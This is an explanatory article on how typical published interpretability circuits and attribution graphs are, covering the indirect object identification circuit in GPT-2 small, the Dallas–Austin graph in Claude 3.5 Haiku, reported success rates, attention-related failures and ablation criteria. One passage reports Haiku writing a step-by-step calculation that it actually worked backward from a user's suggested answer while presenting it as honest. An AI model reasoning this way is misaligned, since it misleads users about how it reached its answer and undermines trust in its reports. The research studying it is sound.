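# How representative published circuits and attribution graphs are of a language model's mechanisms

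## Circuits, attribution graphs and the question of typicality

Mechanistic interpretability examines a neural network's learned weights and internal activity to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of the best-known work on language models consists of case studies, in which a team picks one behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and describes the parts of the model that produce it. The cases are few and the models are very large, so a reader of one of these papers learns a good deal about one behavior but has to guess how the model produces others.

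How good that guess is depends on how typical the cases are. Typicality is separate from correctness, and a case can lack either. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behavior, and that an intervention that works in one model may not work in another.

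### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, which at first encodes only the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so later layers work on the sum of everything the earlier ones contributed. A last matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits.

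Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position (the attention pattern), then transforms some of the information from the heavily weighted positions and copies it into the current one. Separate sets of parameters determine the attention pattern and what the head copies. MLP blocks work within one position at a time, passing the stream through a large set of artificial neurons and adding the result. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

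### A circuit for one task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers propose is responsible for some behavior.

Wang and colleagues study indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They measure performance mainly by the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occur twice, and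 saying the one left over. They argue that a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small does roughly that.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by running it alone, which they do by ablating everything outside it. To ablate a component, they replace its activity with zero, with its average, or with its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues use averages because, they argue, zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on a head's usual output as a kind of constant. The ablated model still maps prompts to logits, so they can compare its outputs with the full model's.

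Researchers can compare a circuit with the full model by three standards. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance on the task. Completeness is whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test it, researchers remove the same parts from both the circuit and the model and check whether the two still behave alike. Minimality is whether every component in the circuit is needed. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete, for instance if it leaves out a spare mechanism that the model uses only when the main one breaks.

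### From neurons to features

The IOI circuit consists of whole attention heads, and Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks. Single neurons in those blocks are usually hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A space of a thousand dimensions has room for at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more properties than that has to let some directions overlap. The overlap seldom causes interference when most properties are absent from most inputs, because properties with overlapping directions then rarely occur together.

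So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activity that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning a person can describe, such as "Texas" or "words that rhyme with *it*". Researchers find features by training a second network. The best-known cases use a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*.

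A cross-layer transcoder has a bank of features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. When it is active, it contributes to an imitation of the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later MLP block. If a(k) stands for the feature activations at layer k, the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

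where each W is a learned matrix. Training pushes ŷ(ℓ) toward the true output y(ℓ) and at the same time penalizes having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### The replacement model, and its local version

Take the original model, remove the MLP blocks, and put the transcoder's imitations in their place. The result is the replacement model. Its attention heads still compute as usual, though now on a slightly wrong residual stream, and small errors in early layers grow into larger ones later. Ameisen and colleagues checked how often its top next token agreed with the original's. On an 18-layer research model, with their largest transcoder, the answer was 50% of the time. (They had sampled prompts that the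 original got right, but with less than 80% confidence, to keep trivially easy tokens out of the count.)

A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is corrected for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalize the model's activity at the values recorded in that run. They also add an error term to each imitated MLP output, equal to the part of the original output that the features missed, e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ).

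The output now matches the original exactly, but it would do so however good or bad the features were, because the error term supplies whatever they miss. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 10. If the features reconstruct 7, the error term is 3 and the total is 10. If the features are useless and reconstruct 0, the error term is 10 and the total is still 10. The match also holds only for that prompt. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that the error terms in the version they use are specific to one input, so the equivalence with the original model is too.

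A transcoder with no error might still produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original model's. The replacement should also respond to interventions as the original does, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

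They also give an example of how the routes could differ. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they built one graph with a separate transcoder for each layer, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. In the cross-layer version, single early features write directly to all the later layers, and the repeated reinforcement disappears. If the original model does contain that reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism even though it matches the output perfectly.

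### The Dallas–Austin graph

With attention and normalization fixed, the remaining computation between one feature and the next is linear. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution can be measured. An attribution graph records these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for the error terms. An edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't explain what produced them.

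A raw attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Researchers prune it to the most influential part, then merge by hand features that play similar roles into supernodes. A published diagram with half a dozen boxes is the result of both steps.

The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

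In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes saying the name of some capital. The Texas features and this group both feed features that promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that real two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut, and they then tested the two-step part by suppressing groups of features in the original model. People who retell the case as "the model reasons in two steps" usually leave out the shortcut.

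The Dallas graph and the IOI circuit are quite different objects, though people call both "circuits". The IOI circuit is a claim about a whole family of sentences, and its components are attention heads. The Dallas graph describes a single prompt, and its components are features that stand in for MLP blocks. Their omissions are almost complementary, because Wang and colleagues explain where heads attend but not what the MLPs do, while an attribution graph is computed with the attention patterns held fixed and does not explain how they arose. Ameisen and colleagues call their graph only "locally valid" and say the long-term goal of circuit research is an object whose parts and connections hold across all inputs.

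### Four claims of growing breadth

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the selection is a "biased sample" that reflects the limits of their tools. In its public announcement of the same research, Anthropic refers to "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors". The two descriptions are strictly compatible, because a rhyming couplet can be representative of rhyming even if the ten behaviors are not representative of the model. But someone who saw only the announcement would have little reason to read it that narrowly.

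At least four different claims are in play, and they're easy to run together.

| Claim | For the Dallas graph | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt claim: this mechanism operates on this prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku gets to "Austin" partly by way of Texas | Interventions on the original model; measures of how much influence comes from error nodes |
| Task claim: it operates across the task | The same holds for other cities and other wordings | Ablations and interventions over many prompts, including kinds that played no part in finding the mechanism |
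| Model claim: most behaviors of this model have mechanisms of this kind | Most of what Haiku does breaks down into short chains of nameable steps | Counts of successes and failures over behaviors chosen without regard to whether the method works on them |
| General claim: models in general do | The same is true of other language models | Repetition in models of other sizes, families and training runs |

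These claims differ in breadth, and the evidence for them can also differ in depth. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels of evidence, from its mere presence in the model's activity up to an explanation of the computation. A feature may have a good verbal description even though the network never uses it. A study that intervenes on every step of one graph is deep but narrow, while one that labels thousands of features and intervenes on none is broad but shallow.

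One prompt is enough to establish the prompt claim. If the Texas step holds up under intervention, then a language model has at least once computed an intermediate fact that it did not write down. That single case would refute the view that such models only ever retrieve memorized completions.

An attribution graph can be right about its own prompt and still be a poor guide to how a model handles the wider task. Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word to come is "accountant". In Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, their graph for this prompt contains features for the planned word that help to select the article. They then set these features to zero across a dataset of 458 descriptions. The models got worse at choosing "an", but there was almost no effect where the right article was "a".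 By their counts, "a" is correct in 353 of the 458 cases, about three quarters, so the accountant graph doesn't explain how the models handle most of the task.

Wang and colleagues have a stronger case here because they worked from the start with a distribution of sentences, generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For attribution graphs, the nearest equivalent is a large batch of graphs for one task. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a set of 100 capital-city prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt has the form "The capital of the state containing … is", with "country" replacing "state" in some. The set therefore provides good evidence about the effect of changing the city, but almost none about the effect of changing the wording.

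No amount of further work on the Dallas example would support the claim that the model's behaviors generally have mechanisms of this kind. To assess that claim, we would need to know how many behaviors the researchers tried, how they chose them, and how many produced clear results. Selection is a worse problem here than the small number of cases. Ameisen and colleagues say that they focused on cases where the interesting part of the computation does not lie in the attention patterns, because their graphs can't explain those. Behaviors are therefore published partly because they have the kind of mechanism that the method can display, and a hundred more cases chosen this way would carry the same bias. The phrase "of this kind" is also somewhat vague. The claim is trivially true if the phrase means only that a model's outputs have internal causes. It is more interesting if the phrase means that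 a person could follow the main steps in a diagram, but then the failures count as evidence against it.

To test the general claim on a second model, researchers have to check whether it has components with the same roles, whether those components connect in the same way, and whether removing them does the same damage. Matching answers are not enough, because two models can both complete the Dallas prompt with "Austin" even if one gets there mainly through Texas and the other mainly through the shortcut.

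## What authors report about success rates and failures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases in their paper are among these successes.

### A quarter of the prompts, half of the poems

The one-quarter figure is useful, but the paper leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret it. Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely, and they don't report how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, or what an insight had to include to be satisfying. The figure could mean ten successes out of forty or two hundred out of eight hundred. When a graph does work, they say, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. How long to work on a graph before giving up is a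 matter of judgment, so a more patient team might have reported a higher rate.

The choice of prompts is a bigger unknown. People testing a new tool may start with prompts they expect to suit it, so the success rate on ordinary prompts could be lower than a quarter. It could also be higher, if they chose hard prompts to find out where the tool fails.

Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so success on a quarter of the prompts doesn't mean they have explained a quarter of the model. A failed graph doesn't show that the model lacks a mechanism a person could follow, since the transcoder may have caused the failure.

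The same ambiguity affects their other figure, for rhyming poems. In their main example, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" are active before the model begins the line that ends with it, which they interpret as planning. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They leave open whether the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other half or the model doesn't always plan. If the feature labels are accurate, the model planned in at least about half of those poems. This isn't an estimate for poems in general, because again they don't report how many they investigated or how they chose them.

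Lindsey and colleagues write that their results "are only claims about specific examples". They say that planning is probably more widespread than their few poems show, but that they don't intend to claim so. Their introduction, however, states that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally. That is a claim about frequency, which a set of hand-picked successes can't support.

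Two of their practices limit the selection. They tried to run validation experiments only after choosing a case, so that the results would not influence their choice. They also fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions. Most of the selection therefore happened earlier, when they decided which graphs were worth pursuing. They say the graphs revealed mechanisms that nobody would have guessed, but they call this judgment subjective because they neither preregistered hypotheses nor ran a blinded comparison.

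Lindsey and colleagues are most cautious about using these methods in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They say that searching a model and finding nothing wrong would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because the search could easily have missed the problem.

Let D be the probability that the method would reveal a dangerous computation if there were one, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − D. Someone who initially put the probability of danger at 50% should lower it to about 9% if D is 0.9, but only to about 43% if D is 0.25. The graphs' success on a quarter of prompts doesn't measure D, which could well be lower for dangerous behavior, given the kinds of prompt on which the graphs fail.

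### When attention does the deciding

Several of the published failures come from holding attention fixed. A graph built this way can show what the attention heads copy, but not why they read from one position rather than another.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what followed it. The attribution graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" to the output and to features that promote saying "Sally". It correctly shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but not why the attention heads read from "Sally" rather than from "visiting" or "sad". They did so because "Sally" came right after "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain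 this in small attention-only models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that one might see the new graph as "a kind of regression".

The same difficulty arises whenever the model copies its answer from the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues list copied words as a general category of failure. Indirect object identification is an example, because the answer, "Mary", is copied from the prompt. Much of the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe directs attention toward "Mary" and away from "John". A graph with fixed attention would connect the "Mary" in the prompt to the "Mary" in the output but explain little about how the model ruled out "John".

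A knowledgeable reader can at least guess the missing step in induction, but this is harder for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The main path in the graph runs through a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because the crucial step was attending to option B. They later found three features that appear to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but they could only conjecture how the features affected attention.

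Ameisen and colleagues report "many cases" in which the graphs are "essentially useless" because they don't explain where attention heads attend, and they suspect that attention is the crux across a wide variety of prompts. Graphs that count as successes also have this gap. The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces each of the three letters to its word but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend.

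A case of dishonest reasoning shows a more consequential gap. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the value of floor(5·cos(23423)) in a prompt where the user claimed to have worked out an answer by hand. The model wrote a step-by-step solution, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to the user's answer. The graph reveals that the model worked backwards, even though the written steps look like an honest calculation. It doesn't reveal why the model attended to the user's answer at all, which someone would need to know to predict when the model would do this again. Lindsey and colleagues guess that features related to sycophancy or to using hints may be involved.

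### Unfamiliar text and silent features

Graphs can also fail for reasons unrelated to attention. A transcoder learns features for the kinds of text in its training data, and it reproduces the model's activity poorly on text unlike that. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active at the start of the reply, but they can't be traced back to the request because the paths end at the error nodes.

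In the published case about refusals, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. Features for the danger of mixing the two activate features for harmful requests, which in turn activate features for refusing. Both prompts ended in a refusal, but only the plainly worded one produced a graph that a person can follow. People who try to get around a model's safety training often disguise their requests, so the plainly worded case is less relevant to misuse.

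A model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. For Batkin, the model apologized and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph for that reply contains "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. For Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

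Attribution graphs normally contain only active features, so the graph for the Jordan prompt would leave out the suppressed ones and would not show why the model answered. Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing two prompts that differed in just the right way, which requires some idea of what to look for. Without that, a researcher would have to search tens of millions of inactive features on every prompt, nearly all of them irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate, but only as possible future work.

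The same difficulty affects any question about why a model did *not* do something. For example, a model may go along with a harmful request because its refusal features stayed inactive, and Lindsey and colleagues say they have trouble explaining such cases.

### "Interesting" and "boring" parts of a graph

Selection also happens within a graph. Lindsey and colleagues call a circuit "boring" if it fulfills a basic, obvious role, and they say that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt are boring. In an addition problem, many features seem to represent only that the text is about numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output some number or other. The model needs these features, but they don't help explain which number it outputs. The parts of the graph that do help explain this are the "interesting" ones.

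It is reasonable to leave the uninteresting parts out of an explanation. A person explaining how they added 36 and 59 wouldn't start by saying that they recognized an addition problem. But which parts are interesting depends on the question. The number features are the whole explanation for why the model answered with a number rather than a word, but they are uninteresting if the question is why it answered 95 rather than 94. A diagram of only the interesting part therefore depends on an unstated choice of question.

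Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the subgraphs in their diagrams are sufficient to produce the model's answer, because the subgraphs often leave out parts that are boring but necessary. The Dallas diagram differs in this respect from the circuit for indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues intended to work with everything else ablated. As one remedy, Ameisen and colleagues propose setting aside the features that are active on every prompt in a family of related prompts. This would give researchers an explicit rule for which features count as interesting, and they could then measure how much the diagram had left out.

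If most of a graph is routine, then published diagrams mainly show its unusual parts, such as rhyme planning and two-step recall. They show very little of the routine computation that makes up most of what is active on any prompt.

### The direction of the bias

Lindsey and colleagues report failures beyond those involving copied words, attention, unfamiliar text and inactive features. Their graphs explain one output token at a time, so they do badly on reasoning that spans several sentences and has no single decisive token. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Tracing loses information at every step, so it captures long internal chains less accurately than short ones, and the graphs of long chains are also harder to read.

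These limits bias the published cases toward short prompts about familiar things, where the answer is a single token, the model reaches it in a few steps, and little depends on how the attention patterns formed. We don't know how large the bias is, because that depends on how common the excluded kinds of behavior are in the model, which we can't estimate from the successful cases.

Lindsey and colleagues observe more broadly that the model often seems to use attention early to move the information it needs to the final position, then does most of the computation there. In many of their pruned graphs, earlier positions have nodes only in early layers, while the final position has nodes in all layers. Haiku may generally work this way. But one might also expect this pattern after setting aside the prompts in which attention is central, so it is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

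"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that almost every prompt investigated involved several parallel paths, as with the two-step route and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. It calls this "the rule, not the exception", and describes massive complexity, even in relatively simple contexts, as its most consistent finding. This observation is less vulnerable to the bias toward simple prompts, which should have made such complexity harder to find. If short and easy prompts already involve several competing paths, longer and harder ones probably do too.

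### What work on attributing attention has recovered

The estimate of a quarter dates from March 2025. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to some of the prompts where the analysis had failed, using a method for explaining attention patterns described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Their method relies on the way a head calculates attention. The position that is reading supplies a query, and each position it could read from supplies a key. Before normalization, the attention score is

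score = xᵀ·W·z

where x is the residual stream at the reading position, z is the residual stream at the position it might read from, and W is a matrix made from the head's parameters. Suppose that features account for x as a sum of terms aᵢuᵢ and for z as a sum of terms bⱼvⱼ, where a and b are activations and u and v are directions. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ·W·vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

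Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features, so a researcher can sort the pairs by size and read the largest ones. But the number of pairs grows quickly. With a hundred active features at each position, there are ten thousand pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

The method must also identify which heads carry each edge in the graph. This is difficult when two features are many layers apart, because information may pass through a chain of heads. A model with 12 heads per layer has 1,728 possible chains that use one head in each of three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the residual stream at every layer with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. Each edge then crosses only one layer. However, this approach loses the transcoder's linear treatment of the MLP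 blocks, and they acknowledge that the resulting attributions may be harder to interpret or more specific to a single prompt.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that the heads which carry "Sally" forward combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as such a name by matching features for first names with features for the titles that precede them. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only within the attention calculation of selected heads, roughly 3 to 10% of the total. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer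 than half as many.

For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found heads that always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for picking an option. They suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, added them to A or to C, and report that these experiments validated the mechanism. They also explained an edge in an older graph, which shows how Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). That graph connected features for smallness to features for largeness without showing why. The heads responsible for the connection respond to features for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit".

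Kamath and colleagues' method recovered the missing step on several prompts where the older graphs had left it out. This is good evidence that the older method was at fault and that Haiku does have a describable mechanism in these cases. It is weaker evidence about attention in general, because Kamath and colleagues again present only a handful of worked cases, and they had hypotheses about some of them in advance. A head's attention weights at a given position add up to one, so a word can get most of the attention because its own score is high or because all the others are low. The new method breaks down each score separately, and a person still has to search by hand for the important inhibitory effects. Kamath and colleagues also leave out the effect of word order, which would matter if a text mentioned two different aunts.

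Their labels for heads apply only to the prompt being studied, and they don't expect a head to play just one role on broader data. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, repeats this warning when presenting HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads. It says earlier work has shown that a head's behavior can look quite different on varied text than on one dataset.

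*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) directly accounts for the competition between tokens for a head's attention. Its method, ACC++, builds on *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), which looked for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a particular token. ACC++ splits each head's matrix W into separate directions and treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal. It then removes the signals with the largest effect, one by one, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. Because ACC++ measures the attention weight after normalization, a signal counts only if it increases attention to the token relative to other tokens. The method needs no replacement model, so it avoids transcoder errors.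 But the nodes of the resulting graph are whole heads and MLP blocks, which are less detailed than features.

Franco and colleagues traced 100 randomly sampled prompts from the indirect object task in three models and collected between 13,000 and 23,000 signals from each model. A language model wrote a short description of every signal, and they then tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often on text where the signal was strong than on random text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M (another small open model), and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. We know the number of attempts, the sampling method and the criterion for success for these rates, but not for the quarter of prompts. The test is lenient, though. Franco and colleagues say it is meant to distinguish signal from noise, and a description can pass without explaining very much.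 The prompts also come from a single task, and the lowest rate is for the largest of the three models.

Some researchers have tried to make attention easier to explain by changing what they analyze. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains a GPT-2 model so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, the sparse model's graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces both the attention layers and the MLP blocks of a two-layer transformer with sparse parts. The graph recovers induction, which is missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph, but the model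 was too limited to show anything more interesting.

Progress on measuring the remaining gap has been more modest. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among the features it identifies and reports the share left unexplained, roughly as error nodes do for MLP blocks. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, still treats attention patterns as constants and leaves their causes to future work. It does so for tractability, as earlier studies of language models did.

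## Ablation tests of the indirect object identification circuit

The circuit for indirect object identification explains attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit across a whole task by ablating parts of GPT-2 small and averaging the effects over many generated sentences. They scored their explanation against three criteria, which later researchers have reused, criticized and revised. The circuit does well on some of these criteria but badly on the hardest one.

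### Seven classes of attention head

"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm runs mostly at the second "John" and the final "to".

At the second "John", three Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Two Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and four Induction Heads at the second "John" attend to "went" and use this information to write a similar signal. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", read these signals, and use them to turn the attention of the three Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name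 they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

The other ten heads fit less neatly into the three steps. Two Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads don't normally move "Mary" to the output, but they do so when researchers knock out the regular Name Mover Heads.

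These 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The paper gives 1.1% because it counts each head at each token position as a separate node.

### Tracing the heads back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which measures how much one head directly affects another component. They paired each sentence with one from the same template that had three unrelated names and no single right answer, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They ran the model on both sentences and stored every head's output.

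They then reran the model on the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its value on the partner sentence. They froze all the other heads, so the change could reach the target component only directly or through MLP blocks. In a final run, they gave the target this altered input and let everything after it compute as usual. A large drop in the logit difference means the route from that head to the target matters.

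When patching targeted the output logits, only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching three of them, named the Name Movers, lowered the logit difference, while patching two others, named the Negative Name Movers, raised it. The next round targeted the Name Movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and revealed the S-Inhibition Heads. Further rounds revealed the heads that detect the repeated name.

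Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so each class of heads needed its own experiments. To check that the Name Movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

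The experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads changed the story somewhat. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences where the repeated name was different, or where the two names had swapped places. They found two separate signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. The resulting logit difference is roughly

2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name, and T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is for the other name. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. When they reversed only the position signal, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". "Discard any name that occurs twice" is therefore a loose description of the mechanism, because the model relies more on *where*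 the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is.

The evidence about the earliest heads is more mixed. On repeated sequences of random tokens, two of the Induction Heads, two of the Duplicate Token Heads and both Previous Token Heads score among the highest in the model for the behavior their labels describe. This is good evidence that the labels fit these six heads outside indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues call the other three heads in these classes "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear. They say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time and did not investigate how the Induction Heads' output comes to work as a position signal.

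### The spare heads

Most classes have several heads that do much the same thing. To check whether they had missed any, the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers, the heads that write the answer, at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although one would expect the model to fail without these heads.

The researchers then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Other heads now had a large direct effect on the output, and the researchers classed the eight strongest unclassified ones as Backup Name Movers. Only four of these closely resemble the regular Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The Negative Name Movers also lowered the score of "Mary" less than before, and one of them began to raise it. The researchers hypothesize that the model learned to compensate because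 of dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but the cause has not been established.

Ablation measures how well a model performs without a component, and the remaining components may behave differently once it is removed. The result can therefore understate the component's role in the intact model. A researcher who ablated the Name Movers first and saw a 5% loss might have concluded that they hardly matter, even though they do most of the copying when nothing is ablated.

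It also makes the circuit's boundary a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues describe their selection of backup heads as arbitrary, but say the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behavior. In their abstract for the ICLR conference, they count 28 heads instead of 26. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) list 18 heads in six groups, which is the circuit without its eight backup heads. They use this list as one of the reference answers for grading AI agents that try to work out what each component does, but warn that such expert descriptions can be subjective or incomplete.

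### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Testing the circuit formally requires running only part of the model. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and K a set of heads to remove. F(C) is the average logit difference over the task's sentences when only the heads in C work normally, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K.

To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replace its output with its average over the partner sentences, those with three unrelated names. They don't average over ordinary IOI sentences, because every one of those contains a repeated name, and the average would still carry that fact. They also average only within a template, so that a head's information about grammar survives. (Other ways of ablating can give quite different scores.) The three criteria are then:

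- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some K, a subset of C that leaves out v, for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The paper sets no thresholds for "small" and "large".

An example adapted from one in the paper shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can produce the right answer alone. Performance is 1 if the model gets the answer right and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher finds head A and proposes it as the whole circuit.

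| Heads removed | Circuit containing only A | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit contains only head A and is perfectly faithful, because A alone performs as well as the model. But when A is removed from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 1, because head B still works. This gap is the largest possible, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B to the circuit closes the gap, because the circuit and the model then both score 1 when one head is removed and 0 when both are.

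The same example explains the odd wording of the minimality criterion. In the two-head circuit, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so both heads look unnecessary. The criterion therefore allows the researcher to remove other heads first. With B already gone, removing A takes the score from 1 to 0, which shows that A contributes.

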